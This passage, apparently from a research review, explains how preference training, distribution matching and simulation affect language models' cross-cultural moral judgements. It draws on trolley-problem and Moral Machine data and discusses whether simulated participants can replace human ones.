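A reward gap of 0 means that raters are evenly split between two answers, and a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer answer 1. The developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula does not identify the rater, so a choice made in Japan counts the same as one made in Brazil.

In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to maximise

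average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise the model for moving away from where it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that scores well. It would also give only the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that even if 51% of raters preferred one answer and 49% the other, the model would maximise its reward by always giving the first.

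With the penalty, the best possible compromise has an exact solution. For a choice between two answers, it is

trained odds = starting odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

where the odds are the probability of answer 1 divided by the probability of answer 2.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution by a shorter route. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward gap in terms of the two language models:

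r₁ − r₂ = β × ln(trained odds / starting odds)

Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that DPO performs somewhat worse in practice, but in theory it produces the same answers from the same data, including the distortion described next.

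### Two countries in one pool

Suppose 80% of people in Country A and 40% of people in Country B would spare the young. The countries are the same size, so when a developer pools their choices, 60% favour the young. The reward gap that fits this split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to choose either side and β is 0.1, the trained odds are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model spares the young about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the raters would.

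The exaggeration comes from dividing the reward gap by 0.1, which makes it ten times as large. The direction is also wrong for Country B, where most people would spare the old.

The developer could try to correct this by naming the country in every prompt, so that the reward model learns a separate gap for each. The gaps would be 1.386 for Country A and −0.405 for Country B. The table shows the results, along with those for a stronger penalty.

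| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% |
| Pooled choices, β = 0.1 | 98% | 98% |
| Country named, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| Country named, β = 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Country named, β = 1, starting model spares the young 90% of the time | 97% | 86% |

Naming the country restores the human majority's answer in both countries, but makes the model's responses too extreme. A 40-point difference between the countries becomes a 98-point difference, and almost all disagreement within each country disappears. The model's errors are 20 and 38 points, so on average it is further from the human rates than a coin flip, which would be off by 30 and 10 points.

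Setting β to 1 gives exactly the right shares, but only if the starting model is evenly split. If it already spares the young 90% of the time, the trained model keeps that default and favours the young in both countries. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's bias persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a starting model that never gives a particular answer will never learn to give it, however many raters prefer it.

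These figures describe where training is heading, but developers often stop it earlier for other reasons, which reduces the distortion without removing its cause. Xiao and colleagues found that their starting models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, strongly favoured one answer in most pairs, while the reward models were more evenly divided. A likely reason is that the answers differed in length, since longer texts are less probable. One-letter answers to a trolley problem would avoid this, but a model can still strongly favour one choice in the dilemma itself, such as always pulling the lever in Switch.

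One remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for giving varied answers. With the right bonus, the probability of each answer is proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60–40 split from any starting point. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on OPT, the model's text became nearly random, because the bonus also rewarded meaningless strings of words. Limiting the bonus to plausible text worked better, reducing the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, where 0 would be a perfect match. Even a model that perfectly matched the pooled choices would give the same 60% for both countries.

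### Whose opinions early chat models moved towards

Developers do not normally train chat models on trolley problems. Their raters mostly compare replies to everyday requests, but training on their preferences can still change which country's opinions a model resembles. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares two base models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with four chat models built on them. It uses 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered.

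Before the additional training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion on a similarity scale, and afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model's lean towards the United States over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over China from 1.4 to 3.1. Its relative agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other chat models showed similar trends, and all of them switched from agreeing more with Nigeria to agreeing more with the United States.

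The whole shift cannot be attributed to American raters, because the comparison covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred answers for three of the four chat models. The shifts are also small, and the models are old. The study is better evidence that general-purpose training can accidentally alter cross-cultural comparisons than that it does so in any particular way today.

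Ryan and colleagues also found that a reward model's preferences may not carry over to the language model trained with it. They used the reward model behind Starling, one of the four chat models, to score different countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with how favourably Americans had rated the same countries in a 2017 poll. Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that training leaves preferences unchanged on questions unlike the training prompts. If so, a model trained on raters' comparisons of travel tips and cover letters may learn little about their views on trolley problems.

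Preference training may still pass on some of their views on saving lives. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared versions of the same open models before and after DPO. The training consistently strengthened the models' preference for saving the larger group. On the study's measure, this preference rose from 0.59 to 0.65 in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and from 0.50 to 0.62 in Instella 3B. In the larger models, however, the reasoning moved towards rules and duties. A model's choices and explanations can therefore move in opposite directions, so scoring only one could misrepresent the training's effect.

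When the training data do concern morality, the effect can be much more direct. *Histoires Morales* (2025) used DPO on short French and English stories to make a model prefer either moral or immoral actions, and both versions of the training worked. Preference training moves a model towards whatever the developer's comparisons favour, whether or not people think it is right.

### When all the answers on offer are alike

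Raters can only express a preference between answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models offer people a wide enough choice. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for advice, and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies were written to reflect different values, such as secular, traditional or a balance of the two.

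People within every country differed widely. In a separate test, 21 models wrote their own replies to the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified the values in them. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security. The range of values in these replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. In other languages, especially Hindi, the models moved somewhat away from this range.

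Drawing more replies from one model adds little variety in the values expressed. Averaged over models, only 15% of sets of four replies included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed values emphasising security. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because replies can differ in wording but express the same values.

This uniformity undermines the training that follows. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each of the four kinds of values using PRISM, an existing dataset in which people compared replies from 21 models. Prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning all worked poorly because the replies gave raters too few examples of the less common values to choose from.

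Zhang and colleagues solved this simply by asking one model to write four replies that represent diverse values, which raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of security-oriented values to 53%. All the training methods then learned every kind of value better, and this single model was a better source of replies than 21 models sampled in the usual way. Evidently, the models could express these values but did not by default. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the five countries.

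Raters who choose between the two fixed options in a trolley problem can always pick the side they agree with, but they may not be able to if they compare written answers instead. Five recent models all judged it permissible to pull the lever in Switch, so raters shown their replies would choose between five defences of the same act. The 19% of people who would not divert the trolley could only pick the argument they disliked least, and their choices would count as support for diverting it.

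### Answering like a randomly chosen rater

Pooling many people's choices is a form of voting, although developers rarely describe it that way. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF has the same average effect on people as a voting rule in which the model answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice.

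In the earlier example, a 60% majority led to a model that spared the young 98% of the time, whereas a model that copied random raters would do so 60% of the time. The results differ because the two analyses assume different final steps. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model answer with the probabilities that best fit the raters' choices, which corresponds to β = 1 and a starting model that favours neither option. With a weaker penalty, the model instead chooses the majority's answer almost every time.

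Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. Suppose everyone in the two countries cares equally about the outcome. If a car always spares the young, 60% of people get the outcome they want. If it copies a random person each time, it reproduces the pooled answers perfectly, but only 52% of people get the outcome they want (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% from a coin flip. Accurate simulation is therefore a poor way to satisfy a divided population, and a model that satisfies as many people as possible simulates that population poorly because it never gives the minority's answer.

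Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from real choices, accounting for how strongly each person seemed to care. They compared copying a random person with the rule that produces the most total benefit.

| Choices about | Benefit lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|
| kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| chatbot replies (Community Alignment) | 26.0% |
| food donations | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% |

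The loss was largest for the Moral Machine, where people disagreed most about which characters to favour. In the kidney data, people mostly agreed on the direction of each factor's effect but differed in how much it mattered.

The Moral Machine figure may be too high, because it depends on estimates of individual preferences that predict people's choices poorly. In a test on 200 visitors, the estimates predicted only 60% of the choices that had not been used to fit them. Their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance. Errors of this size make people look more divided than they are. The analysis also included only visitors who had answered between 100 and 500 dilemmas, and it compared individuals rather than countries.

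### Training on the whole distribution of answers

A developer can train a model directly for simulation with distribution matching. This method penalises any difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who gave each answer, rather than rewarding the preferred answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the pooled example, the divergence is about 0.90 for a model that spares the young 98% of the time and 0.02 for one that does so 50% of the time. It is zero only at 60%. If the prompt names the country, the divergence is lowest at 80% for Country A and 40% for Country B, whatever the starting model preferred.

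Ordinary fine-tuning on individual choices has the same target, since a model trained on 60 examples of one answer and 40 of the other does best by giving the first a probability of 60%. The exaggeration in preference training therefore comes from maximising a reward, not from learning from human choices as such. In the simplest scenarios of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while unmodified models did so between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. Fine-tuning four open models on the decisions of 132 people, who had each judged 40 cases, brought the models closer to human choices.

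Cao and colleagues tested distribution matching across countries, using the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 150 questions from 46 countries. They then tested the models on countries and questions left out of training. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A score of 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical. As a control, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

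| Test | Prompting only | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| new African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| new middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Training worked better than prompting for every model, and it also helped on a different survey. On Pew Research Center questions asked in ten of the training countries, the same model's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767. Its most probable answer matched the country's most common answer 56% of the time, up from 47%.

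Most of the improvement had little to do with the country. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 82% of its gain over prompting when a random country was named instead of the right one. The average across all seven models was about three-quarters, so they had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. The swapped-profile test on Dao-Sy and colleagues' panels gave a similar result, although distribution matching benefits more consistently from the right country. The right country also helped more on familiar questions (about 0.055 for Llama 3 8B Instruct) than on new ones (0.02 to 0.03). A model can apparently learn how African countries tend to differ on a question it has seen, but has more trouble predicting the differences on a new one.

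Shuffling the answer options lowered Llama's average score from 0.823 to 0.782, slightly more than naming a random country did. This drop is small compared with the effect of training, as Cao and colleagues say, but not compared with the cultural differences the model is supposed to capture.

Even the trained models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do. Before training, the Llama Instruct model made larger but less accurate distinctions between countries. Distribution matching thus tends to understate differences between countries, whereas preference training with the country named turned a moderate difference into an extreme one. Understating a difference is usually safer for a researcher, because it is less likely to produce a false finding about a country.

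Cao and colleagues did not include trolley problems, and their models are useful only for predicting survey answers. But their method suits the Moral Machine data well, because the sparing rates are distributions over two answers and cover 130 countries. A researcher could train a model on most of the countries and test it on the rest.

### Training on moral theories

Developers can also train a model on a principle instead of people's answers, which shows how far moral training carries over to new dilemmas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on the correct choices in economic games, which they calculated from theory. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

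The researchers then gave both versions dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both approved of cars that save the most lives, but they differed on whether they would buy one. The self-interested version became less willing when family members would be passengers, while the moral version's preference stayed the same. The training had therefore affected decisions very different from those in the games. This gives some hope that a model could learn a country's moral outlook from some questions and apply it to others, but a formula with one or two parameters is much easier to learn than the views of a population.

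An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the teacher. It reasoned through 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with rewards for both the decision and the style of reasoning. On new scenarios, the trained model's agreement with the chosen theory, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

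The scores measure agreement with Claude's idea of each theory, since no human utilitarians or deontologists supplied the labels. This may be acceptable for a moral theory, because a reader can check the argument, but argument alone can't establish whether 46% of French people would push the man.

### Simulated judgements as training data

Methods like An and Du's combine simulation and training by having a model play a role and using its answers as training data. In cross-cultural work, a researcher who has no survey of a country could simulate one, then train a model on it so that later users don't need a persona prompt.

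CultureSPA, a method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a single model. The model answers questions on cultural topics twice, once without being told a culture and once as a member of a particular culture. The researchers keep the cases where the answer changes and fine-tune the model on them, either for one culture at a time or for many together. This makes the effect of a persona prompt permanent. The training can make a model apply its cultural knowledge more readily, but the method cannot detect stereotypes, so if a model wrongly changes its answer when told to be Japanese, the method selects that answer for training.

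In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Human Society*, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead took their training data from interactions between simulated agents. The agents drafted answers to sensitive questions, rated and criticised each other's drafts, and revised their own. Liu and colleagues then trained a language model on the drafts, ratings and revisions, without a separate reward model. They reported that this model did better on alignment benchmarks than models trained on a reward, and argued that a reward model is easier to exploit.

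Their comparison measures how well a model behaves by general standards, and gives little evidence of whether it judges as any particular population does. The ratings in the simulated society came from language models, so the trained model learned what those models rate as socially acceptable. The discussion experiments showed that simulated agents tend to converge on the majority view or on their model's default. Training on the outcome of such discussions would build that convergence into the model's parameters.

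Some newer work at least includes a human check. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train models on multilingual dilemmas that language models wrote and validated, but its dataset also includes examples written by people. Without such examples, agreement between models is the only available sign of quality, and it can be misleading.

*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) measured how misleading agreement between models can be. Three native speakers and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled 300 Nepali YouTube comments about migration by features such as the writer's stance and motive. When the models labelled one comment at a time and had to choose a label, they agreed with each other more than the native speakers did (0.72 compared with 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But their accuracy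 against the human labels was only about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. In particular, they agreed on motives for the 39% of comments in which the native speakers saw no stance.

Letting the models answer that a comment expressed no stance raised their accuracy to between 0.75 and 0.86 on comments where the human labels agreed, at least as good as a typical native speaker. Model labels can therefore be good, but the researchers needed the human sample to find out which procedure produced good ones. The procedure also had a large effect on training, and smaller models trained on labels collected in batches through chat windows reached an accuracy of only 0.34. A hybrid for trolley problems would need the same check, with real people from each country judging some of the dilemmas before any simulated answers were used for training.

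### Simulation, preference training and distribution matching compared

No published study seems to have compared these three approaches on trolley cases. Cao and colleagues compared prompting with distribution matching on questions about values, and Zhang and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of preference training on chatbot replies. The table's entries for preference training are therefore based mostly on the mathematics of the two-country example, and its entries for distribution matching mostly on value surveys.

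| | Simulation by prompting | Preference training | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data needed | none on the dilemmas, though some panels use a survey of values | many pairwise choices, labelled by country if the model is to learn differences | the share of people who gave each answer, in many countries |
| Direction | usually right for the strongest shared preferences | right for the pooled majority, wrong for countries that disagree with it | right more often than with prompting |
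| Average strength | often exaggerated | exaggerated when the penalty is weak | close on familiar questions |
| Between-country differences | little evidence of accurate ones | lost when choices are pooled, exaggerated when the prompt names the country | partly learned, but too small |
| Within-country spread | mostly lost | mostly lost when the penalty is weak | largely kept on familiar questions |
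| Lasting effect on the model | none | changes the parameters | changes the parameters of a specialised model |
| Main failure | stereotypes and the model's own defaults | near-unanimity where people disagree | new questions |

Later training may weaken the effects of training on human preferences. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on general examples of helpfulness lowered performance on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points. A developer who trains a model on a country's judgements and later updates it for other purposes would have to test the model on those judgements again. An update can also change how a model responds to a persona prompt, but rewriting a prompt costs far less than repeating the training.

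Existing data would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could take one open model and apply all three methods to the Moral Machine's trolley cases, training on about 30 of the 42 countries and testing on the others. They could also leave Footbridge out of the training and test whether the model can predict it from a country's answers to Switch and Loop. France would be a hard case because its approval drops unusually steeply between Switch and Footbridge. A simple statistical formula fitted to the same 30 countries should serve as the baseline.

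## Using simulated judgements in place of human ones

Prompting, preference training and distribution matching all need human answers, if only to check the results. If simulated judgements were accurate enough, researchers could stop asking people, at least for some studies. Whether they should do so depends on how accurate the simulations are outside the cases already tested, and on what the answers are for.

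### The case for substitution

The most obvious advantage of simulated participants is that they cost less than human ones. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), one exploratory study spent $2,125 on simulated participants instead of an estimated $375,000 on real ones. Simulated participants can also cover more cases, because a model can answer as many dilemmas as the researcher can pay for. If 100 people in a country each complete one Moral Machine session, they answer 1,300 of the 26 million dilemmas that the website can generate.

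Some dilemmas are distressing to read, which Wang and colleagues accept as a possible reason to use a model, although they criticise substitution. Other studies need people who are hard to recruit. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) simulated 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies and gave the simulations sacrificial dilemmas. They based the personas on moral profiles that software derived from the executives' interviews, news coverage and annual reports.

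*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made substitution look realistic. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rate how moral the act was in each of 464 scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

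Dillion and colleagues called the result an anecdote. They suggested using models to refine hypotheses, try out questions and corroborate human data, but did not propose replacing human participants. They also noted that one model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many opinions into one.

They also reported some clear disagreements. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. Consistent with this, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* later found that models ranked published scenarios roughly as people do but differed most on loyalty, rating violations less severely than people did. A correlation across many scenarios can stay high even if a model consistently undervalues one kind of moral concern.

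### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested whether this agreement would hold when a few words were changed. They reworded 30 moral scenarios slightly so that the meaning of each changed. In one, a person campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners instead campaigns to release "rightfully" convicted ones. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

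Four models rated both versions. One of them, CENTAUR, is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings and how far the rewording moved its ratings on average.

| | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
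| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People lowered their rating of the prisoner campaign from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini lowered its rating only from 3.86 to 3.81. It also rated someone who finds a briefcase and looks for its key as highly as someone who looks for its owner. CENTAUR did no better than the Llama model it was built on, although its developers had trained it to predict human answers. According to Neuroscience News, another critical test of CENTAUR also concluded that the model fails to respond to the intent of language.

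The original scenarios were an easy test because people rated them about 2 to 3.5 points above or below neutral. On 21 of them, a rule that gave every good act one fixed rating and every bad act another would correlate at 0.99 with people's average ratings. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score just by telling good acts from bad ones. That ability would not help much with Footbridge, where people split almost evenly.

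The correlation dropped partly because people's ratings of the reworded scenarios lie closer together, which lowers a correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. But the errors also grew. GPT-4o mini rated the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners 1.3 points too high and the one for rightfully convicted prisoners 5.2 points too high.

Some of the new sentences, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, could look like slips, and a model may respond to what the writer presumably meant. However, the instructions warned both people and models that odd wording was not a mistake. Another limitation is that the models date from 2023 to 2025.

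Newer models also have the opposite problem of changing their answers when only the wording changes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.7 Max on three wordings of the same dilemmas. A model's most common answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas, although the models ranked the dilemmas in a similar order under each wording.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to wording on the classic cases. Four OpenAI models almost always chose to divert the trolley under some wordings, but under others some of them often refused or could not decide. On Footbridge, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave utilitarian answers 43 to 71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario. Of the other models, only GPT-4o mini ever did, and only on one wording. An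 earlier study that used a single prompt had understated the difference between the reasoning models and the others about tenfold.

### Dilemmas the models have already read

The near-perfect scores on original scenarios may partly reflect memorization, since models are trained on published research. This is especially likely for trolley cases, because textbooks, news articles and online arguments describe them together with the share of people who would divert the trolley or push the man. Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine's national results in 2018, so any later model may have been trained on them.

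A model that answers "divert" in Switch and "don't push" in Footbridge may be repeating a conclusion it has read. Its success on famous dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that it can predict people's judgements in cases without published answers. Those are the cases where simulation is useful, because researchers can look up published results without simulating anyone.

Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 had not merely memorised their scenarios. Such checks can rule out word-for-word recall, but a model can also learn how people judge a case from texts that describe it in other words.

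In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had assessors compare the moral reasoning of people and six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as people without philosophical training, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each. On 12 new scenarios, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant details. The new scenarios also hid those details among irrelevant ones, so the models' memory of published scenarios may explain only part of the reversal.

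In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases. This is a weakness because later models may have seen those cases in training.

A model's predictions are better evidence when it cannot have seen the data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4's predictions of how much each treatment would change people's answers had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the actual changes, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. This is the strongest result in favour of simulation. However, GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for particular groups than for the whole population, and a cross-cultural simulation has to predict the judgements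 of particular groups.

### Checking a simulation where no human data exist

In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied to Dillion and colleagues that when a model gives a surprising judgement on a dilemma nobody has yet put to people, the only way to find out whether people would agree is to ask them. The model's judgement may depend on a detail that people would ignore.

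The argument rests on three premises:

1. Simulated judgements can replace human ones only where human ones are missing.
2. A model's answer is good evidence only if there is reason to think that the model matches people on that kind of case.
3. The only such reason is a comparison with people's answers to the same kind of case.

If all three are true, researchers can trust a simulation only where they don't need it.

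Defenders of simulation can accept all this and still argue that some new cases are similar to those on which a model has already been tested. An engineer trusts a thermometer at 23 degrees after checking it at 20 and 25. Anthis and colleagues propose publishing a model's predictions alongside human experts' forecasts before anyone collects the human data. If the model's predictions are accurate throughout a field, such as survey experiments, researchers would have more reason to rely on it there, at least for exploratory work.

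The dispute is then about which cases are alike. The reworded scenarios show that similar wording is not enough, since "rightfully" and "wrongfully" differ by only a few letters but have opposite meanings. A Moral Machine dilemma with a new pair of young and old characters is probably close enough to those already tested, but a dilemma with a new way of killing the victim, or a country that no survey has covered, may not be.

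In a trial, Garzon-Vico and colleagues gave 25 of their simulated chief executives moral scores and had each one complete a moral questionnaire. The personas' answers correlated with their scores at 0.60 to 0.67 on four of the five values, but at only 0.18 on respect for authority. This mainly tests whether the model followed the prompt. For the dilemmas, the researchers compared the personas with participants in an earlier study, not with the executives themselves, so even a close match would not be evidence that the personas answer like the executives.

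Harding and colleagues add that moral views change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. A model reflects opinion from the period its training text covers. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding recent news articles to the prompt, but the model would then have to predict how people react to events after its training, which is also untested.

Dillion and colleagues recommended that researchers change their beliefs only slightly in response to simulated data. Harding and colleagues do not dispute this, but they reply that many sources of information can justify a small change of belief without counting as experimental data.

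### Flattened groups

A simulation with accurate averages can still misrepresent the group it simulates. Wang and colleagues argue that training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over its less common ones. Researchers survey a group largely to find out how its members differ, and a model that gives only the typical answer can't show them that. Wang and colleagues also argue that such a model repeats an old injustice to groups that outsiders have long portrayed as all alike.

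Their tests support the claim that models flatten groups. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Simulated non-binary people often described the same difficulty, having their pronouns ignored, while real participants described using more than one set of pronouns or disputes over who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

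The evidence for flattening is more convincing than the explanation given for it. Pretraining, like distribution matching, rewards a model for matching the real shares of answers, so a more likely cause is preference training, which can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that preference training made the GPT models especially flat. If they are right, flattening is a fault of particular models, and developers could avoid it.

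Anthis and colleagues also consider the problem solvable. They cite a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. The interviews also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. But interviewing every participant for an hour or two uses up much of the saving, so the method is worthwhile only if the researcher has many more questions for the same people.

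It also cannot help with people nobody interviews. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and Dillion and colleagues point out that models cannot represent cultures missing from their training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Such people are often expensive to survey, so simulation tends to save the most money where its answers are least trustworthy, even when persona prompts add no stereotypes.

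### A narrower range of questions

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that even accurate simulations could narrow what researchers study. Researchers need existing human data to validate simulated participants, and those data come mostly from simple tasks on a computer. They will therefore trust simulations mainly for such tasks. Because simulations are cheap, research will shift towards the questions they can answer, and researchers may then believe that their findings apply more widely than they do.

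In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) describes a related error, the "illusion of exploratory breadth": mistaking the questions that automated tools can address for all the questions one could ask. According to Nautilus, Crockett and Messeri argue that cheap online recruitment has already drawn scientists towards tests that people can take remotely.

Research on models' moral judgements is narrow. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only five of the 69 papers used anything besides text, and almost all the theories behind the test cases came from Western philosophy and psychology. A model can easily choose between two outcomes in a trolley problem, but it is much harder to learn from it whether a real bystander would freeze, or why people object to pushing a man in front of the trolley. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*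 lists as a fallacy the assumption that a model which matches people's answers also explains them.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, accepts this criticism of models that replace participants, but distinguishes them from models that make it easier to study a wider range of people. For example, a research team might bring more people into the research by using a model to draft a trolley survey in a language the Moral Machine never offered, then having native speakers correct it.

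Anthis and colleagues also defend simulated participants, but for now mainly in pilot and exploratory studies, where they argue that finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. That is reasonable for false positives, because a later study with people will expose them. False negatives are more dangerous. If a simulated pilot shows no difference between two countries on a new dilemma, the researcher may never run the human study that would reveal the mistake. Simulations have reproduced national differences so poorly that this could happen often.

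Harding and colleagues point out that simulated pilot studies also won't identify which questions confuse people, because language models are very good at processing text.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can use simulated and human answers together. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman notes that papers often support simulation by reporting moderate to high correlations with human results. But a correlation does not show how far off the next estimate will be. With a small human sample, researchers can measure the error directly and subtract it from the simulated estimate.

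Suppose a model answers 10,000 different age dilemmas as people in one country would, and spares the young in 70% of them. The researcher picks 200 of the dilemmas at random and puts each to one randomly chosen person from that country. On these 200, the model spares the young 8 percentage points more often than the people do. The corrected estimate is

70% − 8 points = 62%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and a version for machine-learning predictions is known as prediction-powered inference. It does not assume that the model is accurate. A worse model only makes the corrected estimate less certain. The standard error is approximately

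√(σₘ²/N + σ_d²/n)

Here N is the number of simulated answers (10,000) and n is the number of human answers (200). σₘ is the standard deviation of the model's answers, and σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference between the model's answer and the person's on the same dilemma.

Suppose the model and the person disagree on 24% of the shared dilemmas, with the model alone sparing the young in 16% and the person alone in 8%. The 10,000 simulated answers contribute a standard error of 0.5 points and the 200 comparisons contribute 3.4, so simulating a million dilemmas would hardly improve the estimate. Its margin of error is about seven points, so the true rate is probably between 55% and 69%.

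The table shows how the benefit depends on the amount of disagreement. In each row, the model overstates the rate by 8 points. The last column gives how many people would be needed for an equally precise estimate without simulation.

| Dilemmas on which model and person disagree | Margin of error | Equivalent human sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | ±4.8 points | 400 |
| 24% | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| 36% | ±8.3 points | 130 |

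At 24%, the simulation adds nothing, because 200 people alone would give the same precision. At 36%, it makes the estimate worse. A researcher can avoid this by giving the model's answers less weight. With the best weight and a very large simulation, the human sample is worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's on the same cases. If ρ is 0.7, the 200 people are worth about 390. If it is 0.3, they are worth about 220.

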